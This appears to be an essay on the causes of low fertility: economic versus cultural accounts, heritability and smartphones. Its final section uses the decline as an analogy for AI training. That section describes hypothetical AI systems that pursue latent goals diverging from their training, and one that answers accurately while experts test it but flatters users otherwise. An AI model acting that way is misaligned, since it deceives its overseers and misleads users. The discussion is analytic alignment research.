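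The result depends partly on which factors researchers count as economic. In a Medical News Today article, Shenk lists higher educational attainment, formal jobs and the move away from farming among the improvements in economic development that go with lower fertility. But schooling affects more than the income a woman gives up by having children, because girls also learn information and ideas from their teachers. If researchers count education as an economic factor, any influence of those teachers will look like support for the economic explanation.

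A similar problem affects the Ethiopian result. Alvergne and colleagues treated schooling as an individual characteristic, separate from contact with other people. Yet the villages had no off-farm jobs, and no woman continued her education after marriage, so educated women had no salary or studies to protect. Schooling could have made them want more schooling for their children. But they could also have learned about contraception at school, or followed their teachers' example, as *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth* suggests.

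The Polish figures are harder to explain by what children cost a woman herself, because her neighbours' education does not directly change the salary she gives up to have them. It could change what she spends on her children, if she has to keep up with families who send theirs to university. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues reasoned that such competition should affect highly educated women most, and found no sign that it did. But less educated parents may also feel pressure to keep up, and educated communities may have better schools or jobs that the researchers did not measure. Colleran later acknowledged that differences between groups can often be interpreted as either cultural or economic.

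### Starting and stopping

Most of these researchers studied when women started using contraception, or whether they had ever used it. In the Matlab villages, however, about 19% of women using contraception stopped from one year to the next, while about 28% of those not using it started. Some of those who stopped wanted another child, so a fall in use need not mean that a small-family norm had weakened.

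Other women stop using contraception although they still want to avoid or delay a pregnancy. Alvergne and Stevens estimate that one in five women worldwide who have ever used a modern method have done so. The most common reasons are side effects and worries about health, well ahead of cost, supply or a husband's wishes. Heavy bleeding can be frightening and can cause trouble with other people. In Mali, for instance, a woman whose periods become irregular may be accused of witchcraft or immoral behaviour, and may not be allowed to cook or pray.

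Women tell each other about their experiences with contraceptives, so the contacts that spread a method can also spread reasons to give it up. In Nigeria, negative beliefs about contraceptives were more common in communities where more women used them, which suggests that some of the rumours began with real side effects. *Low contraceptive utilization among young married women* (Dingeta, Oljira and colleagues, 2021) found that such beliefs were associated with low use among 3,039 wives aged 14 to 24 in eastern Ethiopia. The study surveyed the women only once, so the beliefs could be a reason for avoiding contraception or a way of justifying that choice.

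If bad experiences become more common as a contraceptive method spreads, talk between women could reverse its spread, which cannot happen in models where people never stop using it. Women can also stop for reasons unrelated to other people's opinions. In Ethiopia, women living in poverty had a 42% higher risk of giving up contraception. One proposed explanation is that standard hormone doses are too strong for women with low natural hormone levels, but nobody has tested this directly.

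Contraceptive use is also a poor measure of the small-family norm where women use it mainly to space births. The Ethiopian women who used it had 3.7 children on average when they started, and some rural Gambian women use it to recover between births so that they can have more. In Poland, by contrast, couples had smaller families mainly by avoiding sex on fertile days. Women over 45 who had used any method had fewer children than those who had used none (3.6 compared with 4.0) and had their last child three years earlier. Only 74 of these older women had ever used what Colleran and Mace call artificial methods, such as the pill, so a survey of modern contraceptives would have missed most of the change.

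Polish women with very religious neighbours were less likely to use artificial methods of contraception, but no less likely to use contraception of some kind. As in Uganda, the people around a woman could influence her choice of method without affecting whether she used contraception.

### Place, stage or method?

The weak result in Ethiopia is probably due largely to the early stage of the decline there. Few women had used contraception, so most had no friend to copy, whereas users were already common in Matlab and Poland. The copying-rules explanation predicts this kind of slow start, so a survey at such an early stage can't count heavily against it.

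A difference in method explains the disagreement within Bangladesh better than the stage of the fertility decline does. Munshi and Myaux asked why a woman started using contraception in one year and not another, while Shenk and colleagues asked why some women had more children than others. Wages and schooling could determine how many children women eventually have, while their neighbours' behaviour determines when they begin to limit births. If copying had become more important as the decline went on, it should have been a strong predictor of fertility in Shenk and colleagues' comparison. They published their results when the national average had already fallen to about 2.3 children per woman, according to *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh*.

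Shenk and colleagues' result is also hard to compare with Colleran and Mace's because their methods differed, although both studies ranked competing explanations by how well they fitted the data. A friend's contraceptive use is a very good predictor partly because it also reflects shared attitudes and local conditions. It can therefore rank above income or schooling even if friends have little influence.

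The earlier Kenyan study provides the best evidence that place matters, because the researchers used the same method in several communities and got different results. Alvergne and colleagues note evidence that learning from friends is more important where the market economy is more developed. Women there have more reason to ask one another about the advantages and disadvantages of a smaller family.

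## Evidence that inherited dispositions still matter

The inherited-drives explanation requires only that people inherit desires, such as those for sex and status, that they can now satisfy without having children. It does not depend on an inherited wish for few children, which the trials and surveys count against. If this explanation is right, small families should leave fewer descendants even in the long run, and people in very different cultures should respond similarly to the same new temptation. Because drives vary in strength, genes should also explain some of the variation in how many children people have.

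### Twins and genomes

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in family size, genes are a likely reason. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences. In the simplest method, researchers estimate it as

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ),

where r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins. In an invented example, correlations of 0.30 and 0.18 give a heritability of 24%. The method assumes that identical twins don't influence each other more than fraternal twins do. That is doubtful for family size, because identical twins are often closer, and a sister's example may matter.

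Zietsch, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2014) studied 16,268 Swedish twins born between 1915 and 1929. They estimated a heritability of 24% for the number of children and 16% for the number of grandchildren.

Other researchers avoid the twin assumption by comparing the DNA of people who are not close relatives. Tropf and colleagues (2015) found that common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in how many children British and Dutch women had, and about 15% of the variation in their age at first birth. The variants responsible have been harder to find. Barban and colleagues (2016) searched the genomes of 343,072 people for links with number of children, and of 251,151 people for links with age at first birth, and found only 12 regions linked to either trait. A score combining many variants predicted about 1% of the variation in age at first birth and even less of the variation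 in number of children. Using larger samples, Mills and colleagues (2021) produced a score that predicted about 5% of the variation in age at first birth.

Genes seem to matter more where people have more choice. Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, compared Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 with others born between 1953 and 1964. The influence of genes on fertility differed between men and women and changed with the conditions each generation faced. The sociologist Richard Udry had already argued that more choice should increase the influence of genes. Where custom decides when women marry and nobody limits births, a woman who strongly wants babies and one who does not may both have seven children. Once they can choose, the first may have four and the second none.

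Heritability can also rise without a change in what genes do. Suppose genetic differences contribute 0.5 to the variance in family size, and everything else contributes 4.5. Heritability is then 10%. If fewer early deaths and more uniform schooling cut the non-genetic contribution to 1.5, heritability rises to 25%, although the genetic contribution is still 0.5.

Twin studies can detect heritable differences in sexual desire, but not a desire that everyone feels equally. Similarly, genes give nearly everyone two legs, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because most people who lack a leg lost it through accident or illness. Heritable differences in family size can also arise through learning. Many of the genetic variants linked to a late first birth are also linked to more years of education. A girl whose genes make her enjoy school may have children later, but only where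 there are schools and where educated women delay having children.

Tropf and colleagues (2017) combined data from seven populations and found evidence that genetic influence on the number of children depends on circumstances. Their estimates of this influence were up to 75% smaller across populations than within them. They found no such gap for height. The same genetic variants therefore probably affect family size differently in different countries and generations, which is hard to reconcile with a simple inherited drive for more or fewer children.

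### Whether small families pay off later

The Swedish study by Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, and found that having a small family did not lead to more descendants in the long run. The gains in education and income from small families were greatest where the family already had high standing, but high standing did not lead to more descendants either.

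The twin study by Zietsch and colleagues supports this result. They found that the genetic influences on number of children overlapped completely with those on number of grandchildren. If some genes had led people to have fewer children but more grandchildren, the overlap would have been smaller.

Both studies cover Swedes of the same generation, who lived through a period of rising wealth and low child mortality. Wealthy descendants might have a larger advantage in a famine or a war. The parents also chose their own family sizes, so they could have passed on a taste for small families along with their money. Even so, the studies are good evidence that modern parents give up descendants for social success.

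### The predicted rebound

Natural selection should favour people who go on having large families. Collins and Page (2019) applied this reasoning to population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. The United Nations had assumed that fertility would settle around a long-run average in countries where it had finished declining. Collins and Page instead treated fertility as heritable. In their model, children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and partly inherit their parents' tendency to have many children, so birth rates rise again.

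A standard formula from animal breeding gives an idea of the speed. The average number of children rises each generation by

h²V/m,

where m is the current average and V is the variance in the number of children. Suppose that m is 1.6 and V is 1.5. With a heritability of 24%, the average rises by about 0.22 per generation and reaches 2.1 after a little more than two generations. With a heritability of 10%, the rise is 0.09 per generation, and it takes more than five.

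The formula assumes that genes that raise fertility now will keep doing so, which the 2017 results from seven populations make doubtful. It also assumes that the environment stops pushing births down. Norway's fertility rate fell from 2.0 to 1.5 during the 2010s, more than twice the increase that selection would produce per generation in the faster example. A rebound could still come later if the environment stabilizes.

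The rebound would not have to be genetic, since Kolk and colleagues' model gives a similar result when parents reliably teach their preference. It is also a separate idea from the claim that births will recover as countries become more developed, which Marois and Lutz dispute in an article summarised in IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?*

### Mismatch accounts from 2026

Mads Larsen and colleagues blame low fertility on free choice of partners combined with contraception. In their account, women evolved to be highly selective about men for short relationships, but more accepting of ordinary men as long-term partners, because children needed a father's support. Jobs and welfare have made that support less important, so women hold out for the most desirable men. Many of these men won't commit, and because of contraception, the sex rarely leads to children. Larsen and colleagues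 call this a "Mating Equilibrium Shift".

Larsen and colleagues point out that the share of Norwegian women aged 20 to 34 who did not live with a partner doubled from 23% in 1977 to 46% in 2022. They also found a correlation of about 0.81 between gender equality and low fertility across 172 countries. But countries with more gender equality are usually richer and have more schools, so the correlation is weak evidence about how women choose partners. They also acknowledge that the latest falls in Nordic fertility came mainly from couples having fewer children, which a shortage of couples does not explain.

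The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft raises further objections in the Institute for Family Studies' *Lab-Made Babies Won't Solve the Fertility Crisis*. In the United States, men in the highest income group are about 57 percentage points more likely ever to marry than men in the lowest, and about 37 points less likely to divorce. If desirable men were avoiding commitment, rich men should marry least. Women with high incomes, who need a man's support least, are also the most likely to marry and have children. Hopcroft accepts that women are on average choosier than men and that poorer men now find it harder to attract a wife, but her evidence counts against the larger claim that women have shifted towards short relationships.

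Rotkirch (2026), in *Think about it all the time*, proposes an account that depends less on partner choice. She argues that people, and young women in particular, evolved to respond to cues about whether it is a good time to have a child. Falling in love, having helpful relatives and holding a friend's baby are encouraging cues, while loneliness, stress and the prospect of losing income are discouraging ones.

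Rotkirch and colleagues tested two such cues using records of people born in Finland between 1960 and 1980. People who had lost a parent or sibling had their first child earlier, and those who stood to lose more income by becoming parents had theirs later. The two effects were independent. A death in the family could signal that life is short, but it could also change a person's inheritance or sense of duty, so the result does not establish an evolved response.

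The evidence on babies is more direct. In Finnish surveys, about one in seven people aged 20 to 59 said they first felt a strong longing for a child when a friend or relative had one. In an American experiment, young adults who saw pictures of happy parents with children reported a stronger longing than those who did not. These findings suggest that the desire for a baby is partly a reaction to seeing one, though they don't show how many extra births follow.

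If that is right, falling births could reinforce themselves. When fewer people have babies, their friends see fewer babies and feel less longing for a baby. In social network data, this would look like people copying a small-family norm, although nobody had learned to want fewer children. Far fewer Finns reported ever having felt the longing in 2023 than in 2007, as we would expect if this were happening. But Rotkirch knows of no study that has measured how exposure to babies has changed in cities, so the size of the effect is unknown.

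In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson asks why harmful habits last. In the past, a group whose customs led to too few children would have shrunk, and other groups would have replaced it or its customs. Hanson thinks this process has become much weaker over the last few centuries, so old habits misfire for longer. Newer misfires include entertainment that distracts people from having children and media that show the lives of the rich in detail.

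Hanson asked five AI language models how much faster cultures would once have corrected such habits, and the median answer was about 5.5 times. At that rate, a correction that used to take 50 years would now take 275. The figure is only a guess, but the argument usefully separates the cause of a harmful habit, which could be an inherited drive, from the reason it persists, which could be weak competition between cultures. High-fertility groups such as the Amish suggest that some of this competition continues.

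### Wanted and actual family size

People in rich countries generally say they want more children than they have. Norwegian women want 2.4 on average, according to a 2020 study by Cools and Strøm, but the country's fertility rate is about 1.4. Americans told Gallup in 2025 that the ideal family has 2.7 children, while the American rate is about 1.6. Miettinen and Szalma reported in 2014 that only 3% of European women aged 18 to 40 considered it ideal to have no children.

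More people are remaining childless. In *The Economics of Childlessness*, Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2026) estimate that if the first-birth rates of a given year continued, around a quarter of people in several Western countries would never become parents, and more than a third in Finland, Japan and Spain.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. A yearly fertility rate falls when women postpone births, even if they eventually have the same number. Stating an ideal also requires no sacrifice, and Gallup asks about families in general rather than what the respondent would give up for a third child. Still, a gap of about one child is too large to dismiss and is a problem for a simple learned-norms account, in which people have few children because they have come to want few. European women who fell short most often gave the lack of the right partner as the reason.

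In a list quoted in *How bad is it?*, the demographer Lyman Stone argues that the number of children people say they want explains long-run national fertility trends far better than any other variable. He thinks people form these preferences from the lives they expect to lead and from comparing themselves with others. Women in rural Burkina Faso wanted six children on average, so the number is evidently not inherited. People may instead inherit the wish to have some children, along with other desires that often outweigh it when they choose between having a baby now and having one later.

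### The fall since about 2010

From 1980 to 2007, American women aged 15 to 44 had between 65 and 70 births per 1,000 each year. The rate then fell to 54 by 2024. The decline continued through the recovery from the recession that began in late 2007, although many people had first blamed the recession for it. Births fell by 70% among women aged 15 to 19 and 47% among those aged 20 to 24, but rose among women in their late thirties. Birth rates also dropped in many other countries at about this time, including the Nordic countries, where generous family policies had seemed to keep them from falling.

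Schooling and women's rights spread at very different times in different countries, so they can't easily explain falls in births that came so close together. Smartphones reached most of the world within about a decade. Do the Math's *The Smartphone Hypothesis* describes a Financial Times chart that lines up countries by the year smartphones became common. They did so in Britain and Australia years before Senegal and Egypt, yet births seem to turn downwards at the same point on the chart. How well the lines match depends on which countries the chart includes and how it defines "common".

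Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, also blame phones. But they found that across 128 countries, teenage births began to fall faster at about the same time, around 2007. This fits poorly with the chart, because smartphones were still rare in poor countries then. Their comparisons within countries are more useful. In the United States and in England and Wales, teenage fertility fell more where mobile coverage was better.

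*Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026), the most detailed study of the phones themselves, relies on the fact that Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network from June 2007 to February 2011. It compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10%. Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0% in the well-covered counties and 13.8% in those with little or no coverage.

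The well-covered counties were also much more urban, so Myers and Hooper adjusted the comparison in two ways. They first gave more weight to poorly covered counties that resembled the well-covered ones in race, politics and urban population. With this weighting, they estimated that iPhone access reduced births by 4.5% at ages 15 to 19 and 3.2% at ages 20 to 24. They then chose weights so that birth trends before 2008 matched, which gave reductions of 8.0% and 6.6%. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimates imply that the iPhone caused 33% to 52% of the fall in the birth rate from 2007 to 2011.

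In 2008 and 2009, when Verizon and Sprint had no iPhone, their coverage made no difference to births among women under 25. By 2011, after both had begun selling other smartphones, teenage births were falling in their coverage areas too. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) presents this as the strongest evidence that smartphones themselves lowered births.

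The demographer Jennifer Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, is not convinced that the iPhone reduced births. AT&T built its network where customers were numerous and well off, and the housing crash hit cities particularly hard. Myers and Hooper adjusted for local unemployment, incomes and house prices, but people in cities could still have responded differently to the same recession. The first adjustment also relied so heavily on a few unusual counties that it effectively had only 77 counties for comparison. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures, which iPhones should not cause.

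The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. About 12 or 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in May 2011. Myers and Hooper calculate that their estimates require births to have fallen by 14 to 37% among potential couples of that age where at least one person had an iPhone. Early iPhones were slow, the App Store didn't open until July 2008, and Instagram launched in October 2010. Myers and Hooper also found no effect among Black women, which they cannot readily explain.

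The study is therefore fair evidence that smartphones lowered births among young women, but weak evidence that they caused a third or more of the fall. It also does not cover the years after 2011, when phones became far more absorbing. Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026) adds that the design can't distinguish delayed births from births that never happened.

### A new stimulus or faster transmission?

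A phone could lower births as a new stimulus, by offering company, entertainment and pornography that compete with meeting people. People would not have to learn a new goal, because the phone would satisfy desires they already had. Alternatively, it could speed up cultural transmission by showing young people many more admired people who are childless or put off having children. Rotkirch notes that users increasingly take cues from strangers with no stake in whether they have a family, which extends Newson and colleagues' argument about the loss of relatives' advice.

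Trends in Americans' behaviour fit the idea that a stimulus is changing what they do. Between 2003 and 2024, the time people aged 15 to 19 spent with friends outside school and work fell from 141 to 43 minutes a day. The share of women aged 25 to 29 who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% in 2002 to 61% in the late 2010s. Ideal family size has stayed above two, so there is little sign that Americans have learned to want very small families.

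The trends fit less well among teenagers, for whom Myers and Hooper estimate the largest effect. About a quarter of women aged 15 to 19 had had sex in the past month in both 2002 and the late 2010s, but the share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Phones may have helped them find information about contraception, which would be learning, but not learning a new goal. Births also fell by similar amounts among married and unmarried women, and for first and later children. If phones reduced births mainly by preventing couples from forming, the effect should have been smaller among married women who were already mothers.

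Copying also does not fully explain the social effect of phones. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model, going out becomes less worthwhile once enough of a teenager's friends stay at home on their phones. A whole group can then stop meeting without any member changing their mind about children.

The American evidence slightly favours a shared stimulus over the spread of a small-family norm. The comparison between phone companies suggests that smartphones mattered and mobile coverage alone did not, but every smartphone brings both distractions and messages. La Ferrara and colleagues could better separate these effects for Brazilian television, because a rival network with different programmes had no significant effect on births. A similar test for phones would compare places where people got the same devices at the same time but saw different things on them.

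## The argument from human behaviour to AI training

Some AI researchers cite contraception as a precedent for AI training. Natural selection favoured large families but produced people who limit them, and these researchers argue that a company could likewise train an AI system to pursue one thing and get a system that pursues another. How well the comparison works depends on whether people already had the goals that lead to small families or learned them during their lives.

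Developers train most AI models by gradient descent. A very large number of adjustable values, called weights, determine how a model responds to an input. During training, a scoring rule called a loss function measures how far each response is from the desired one, and a program changes the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. Natural selection also works by small steps. Developers normally stop changing the weights when they release the model.

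### Stand-ins for fitness

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One is that training a system hard on an exact score does not give it the aim of maximising that score. Natural selection acted strictly on inclusive genetic fitness, but people don't try to maximise it. They want things that used to go with it, such as sex and sweet or fatty food. In the conditions where these desires evolved, satisfying them led to descendants, but technology now lets people satisfy them without having children.

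Yudkowsky also explains why abilities should survive a change of conditions better than goals do. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. A slightly wrong goal may not cause failures, as long as pursuing it scores well on the training examples. People could therefore use their evolved intelligence to reach the Moon, while their desires no longer reliably led to more descendants.

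Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book on superhuman AI. On the book's website, they point out that people compete for promotions and places at elite universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors. They expect that an AI that cared about friendliness only as people care about fitness would eventually find its own equivalent of contraception, satisfying its version of friendliness in ways that no human would want.

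According to *AGI Ruin*, human behaviour diverged from fitness long after people took up farming, when new technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly compared with the pace of selection. Yudkowsky also attributes the divergence to people reflecting on themselves more and being "programmed a lot more by cultural evolution".

If birth rates fell because contraception let people satisfy desires they already had, the parallel in AI is a finished model with a latent goal that it pursues as soon as it can. If they fell because reflection and culture led people to want small families, the parallel is a model that acquires a new goal after release. Yudkowsky treats both causes as parts of one event, but births began to fall long before modern contraceptives existed, which partly separates the two.

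### Two training runs

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the comparison with evolution is a mistake. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable and stop being aligned with what their developers intended. Pope mainly disputes this prediction, but his reply also covers the argument about fitness.

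Pope starts by comparing genes to the code that developers write to set up training, because genes influence how a brain develops, how it learns and which experiences feel rewarding. A person's knowledge and values depend on connections between brain cells that change throughout life, and these connections correspond to a model's weights. Natural selection changes which genes are common, but it does not directly adjust anyone's learned connections. Those connections are lost when the person dies, and only what other people have picked up through culture remains.

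A woman born in 1990 has much the same genes as an ancestral woman, but she has been learning from modern surroundings since birth. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern people are two training runs of the same learning system on different data. A released AI model is instead one trained system that meets new inputs, like an ancestral woman who grew up on the savannah and then moved to a city. Two systems with different training usually behave less alike than one system in two situations, so Pope thinks the human case makes AI models look less predictable than they are.

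Pope uses ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's examples, to show what difference this makes. People evolved taste receptors and a reward system that responds to sugar and fat, not a desire for ice cream itself. Someone who eats ice cream and enjoys it learns to want more, and a person who never got that reward would not learn the desire. Pope concludes that developers should not reward their systems for bad actions. He accepts that this is hard, partly because developers often use a second model to assign rewards and do not know exactly which actions it rewards.

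He also argues that selection could not have produced people who wanted fitness for its own sake. Selection can favour only differences that already exist, and nobody in the ancestral environment could want fitness because nobody had the concept. AI models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about human values, and developers can reward them for acting on those values.

This is a good reason to think fitness was an unusually difficult target. It does not show that training will succeed with an easier one, because a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. For example, many people now understand fitness and still have only two children. Pope can reply that people learned the concept after selection had shaped their reward system, whereas developers can reward a model after it has learned what the developers want. Experiments on AI models are needed to test whether such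 rewards produce the intended goal.

Pope prefers evidence from human learning. In an earlier essay, he roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60% of our evidence about how training shapes values, and evolution only 4%. He later gave more weight to results from AI. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the brain's constant prediction of what it will see and hear with a language model's prediction of text. He said that in both cases, a smaller amount of learning from rewards then directs the abilities learned through prediction.

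Human learning does not always produce the goal of getting more reward, either. Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible pleasure but kill a member of their family. Most people would refuse to press it, because they have learned to care about their family, not just the pleasure that family life brings. He also expects someone who loves dogs to still want dogs to exist after gaining great power. Values learned early can therefore last, which matters for a model that keeps learning after release.

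In the AXRP interview, Pope said that people tell others which desires they would like them to have, and that this feedback influences which of their own desires people endorse. His account therefore allows for learned norms about family size, although he does not discuss them in the interview.

### Old desires, new proportions

Kaj Sotala disagrees with Yudkowsky about what changed. Parents could always limit their families, if only by infanticide, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. Parents also had to want children and want to look after them. Sotala thinks people inherited these and many other desires, and that surroundings and culture determine how much weight each gets. Farmers who need workers may want many children, and foragers who have to carry their children may want few.

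On this view, people who limit their families are still acting on the desires that selection gave them. Sotala adds that the traits selection favoured changed with the environment. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths survived better than light ones, and when the air cleared, the advantage reversed. But developers can keep rewarding the same thing throughout training, so Sotala thinks a model's goals might be more stable than ours were.

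One commenter replied that the danger does not require new desires. The original argument is that the same drives can persist while their effect on fitness changes. Sotala then accepted a weaker version of that argument, in which a disposition keeps operating in new conditions whether or not it still serves its original purpose, but rejected a stronger version, in which we should expect behaviour to depart from the original goal almost beyond recognition.

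The fertility evidence supports the weaker version, because birth rates have fallen a long way but most people still want children. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, protects the child from every disease and leaves its personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it if it were safe and cheap. If so, the desire for children is another stand-in for spreading one's genes, which has lasted longer than the link between sex and births.

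They are probably right about the parents. But Sotala claims only that selection favoured caring for one's children and that people still do it, not that people want to spread their genes. How reassuring this is depends on what developers select for. A developer who wants a kind assistant can reward only behaviour that looks kind to the person or program that assigns the score. The model may learn to be kind, or it may learn to get high scores, and its behaviour can look the same in both cases throughout training.

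Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, goes further and argues that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species, measured by number of gene copies. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might find ruins of earlier, extinct civilisations, and we don't.

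Commenters objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not the population's total size. They described a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but each copy of it in the population slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene would spread to every member of the species even if it drove the species extinct. By the same standard, people who could raise five children and choose to have one are reducing their genes' share, however large the human population is.

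Cannell's measure is also a poor indicator of present behaviour, because the human population would still be large for some time after people stopped replacing themselves. Cannell expects selection to strengthen the desire for descendants if people fail too often to have children, but this takes generations, and developers may not have that long to correct an AI system.

In 2026, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposed selective breeding as a better comparison. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and the conditions they live in, much as developers choose training data and rewards. This made dogs friendlier to people. Gradient descent should give developers even more control, because it adjusts individual weights, while breeders have to wait for useful mutations. Developers can also choose what to reward, while people inherit reward systems that sometimes make cruelty or cheating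 enjoyable.

The critic finds the comparison with dogs only partly reassuring, and suggests that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better. The comparison also leaves out what a dog learns after it is bred. A puppy from a gentle breed can still learn to bite if its owner treats it badly. Breeding affects how easily it learns to bite, but the breeder cannot tell from the puppy alone what the owner will teach it.

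### Is a fresh start reassuring?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that modern people are fresh training runs. What people end up wanting would then depend heavily on what they learn from, the conditions they learn under and their abilities. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques, so Mowshowitz asks why this dependence should reassure anyone.

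In a reply published with Mowshowitz's essay, Pope argues that a system's goals could hardly come from anywhere else. Developers choose the data and the training conditions, so they can influence the outcome. Pope agrees that training the same design on different data leads to different behaviour, but considers this obvious and thinks it does not require evidence from evolution.

Both points are reasonable. The two-training-runs argument removes one reason to expect a finished model to change its behaviour in new conditions, but it is no reason to expect training to go well. It also makes control over the data more important. Developers control much of the data before release but usually less afterwards, when users, websites and other AI systems supply much of what a model encounters.

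Pope also estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, and that only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives as culture. The estimate is very rough because it treats a change in one brain and a generation of natural selection as comparable steps. He uses it to explain why human abilities grew so quickly, but it would also help to explain how family norms could change before selection had much effect on them.

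Like Hanson, Mowshowitz argues that selection was better at limiting cultures that had few children, such as monastic communities, when culture changed slowly. An AI company could have a similar problem if it reviewed its systems every few months while they learned from millions of conversations a day. Unlike natural selection, the company could decide to review them more often or slow their learning.

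Steven Byrnes also distinguishes evolution from learning, arguing in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that training a model is more like a person learning than like a species evolving. He gives the example of developers training a program to play the video game Pac-Man, where a learning algorithm edits the playing algorithm until the program plays well. The usual comparison likens evolution to the learning algorithm and the brain to the playing algorithm. Byrnes objects that the brain is itself a learning algorithm.

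However, he finds a warning in this version too. He imagines a designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests them on the savannah, adjusts them and then leaves them alone. Their descendants get tattoos, worry about walking under ladders and explore imaginary worlds in video games. Some take drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them.

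Ev corresponds to AI programmers, and human learning corresponds to the training of a model. Byrnes concludes that programmers who carefully choose a system's basic drives should still expect to be surprised by what it comes to care about, especially if it can invent new technology. In his story, the surprises come after Ev has stopped supervising, while people are still learning. The story is therefore a better parallel for AI systems that act and learn for long periods without human approval than for a model that answers questions with fixed weights.

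Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* instead compares what a person learns in life to in-context learning. During in-context learning, the text in front of a language model changes its behaviour while its weights stay the same. For example, a model can often do a new task after a user shows it a few examples. Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution, since both are slow and build up the abilities that later learning uses. He also notes that, under certain assumptions, evolution changes a trait in the direction that increases fitness fastest, which is the kind of step that gradient descent takes.

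Buckman's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he points out himself. A model begins a conversation with far more knowledge than a newborn has, and its weights may hold more information than human DNA. A conversation may therefore change the model less than a childhood changes a person. Developers can also save the conversation and train the model on it later, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought.

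| Comparison | What corresponds to natural selection | What corresponds to learning during life | What corresponds to modern life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Gradient descent | Nothing separate | Using the finished model in new conditions |
| Pope | Choosing the training code | Gradient descent | Training another model on different data |
| Byrnes | Programmers choosing the drives and learning rules | Training | AI systems acting for long periods without supervision |
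| Buckman | Gradient descent | In-context learning | Giving the finished model different text |

Learning in new surroundings can contribute to the change in behaviour in every row except the first. The comparisons don't have to be correct in every detail. In practice, it matters most whether an AI system can still learn after its developers have finished testing it.

### One learner or two?

We can write Pope's distinction as a sum. Let B(u, s) be the average number of children that people would have if they grew up with upbringing u and then lived in surroundings s, without learning anything more. The fall in births between the old world and the new one is then

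B(old, old) − B(new, new) = [B(old, old) − B(old, new)] + [B(old, new) − B(new, new)].

The first bracket is the effect of putting people with an old upbringing into new surroundings, and the second is the effect of a new upbringing. In an invented example, births fall from seven to two. If people with the old upbringing would have six children in the new surroundings, the surroundings account for one of the five fewer births and the new upbringing for four. If they would have three, the surroundings account for four and the new upbringing for one.

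The argument about latent goals in a finished AI model works only if the first bracket is large. Nobody can measure its size directly, because people keep learning when their surroundings change. The historical record and the voucher trial in Burkina Faso suggest that new contraceptives did not have a large direct effect by themselves, although the women in the trial already knew about contraception. The iPhone study is better evidence for a direct effect of new technology.

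Pope is therefore right that we cannot treat the whole fertility decline as a trained system meeting new conditions. But "two training runs" is not quite accurate, because people can also change within a lifetime. Women in Matlab and Brazil, for example, apparently changed their behaviour as adults in response to their neighbours or to television.

The people in these examples were more like one learner whose training never ended. That makes the human case more relevant to AI systems that keep learning, because an adult who already has values is closer than a newborn to a trained model.

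Inherited drives are still part of the explanation, since people with an unchanged desire for status may learn to put off having children for a career. A similar problem could arise in an AI system that learns from users' approval after release. Seeking approval might lead it to answer accurately while expert testers are judging it, but to flatter users who prefer flattery. The problem would come from an unchanged reward in new surroundings, although the goal would still be learned.

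The human case therefore provides little evidence about hidden goals in a model that has stopped learning. Such a model could still have them, but the evidence has to come from studying models. The human case is more relevant to learning after deployment, which is any lasting change in a released system's behaviour through context, stored memory, further training or other agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions). If a system learns in these ways, each deployment in effect trains it further, and its behaviour can gradually move away from what it was at release, which is called drift.

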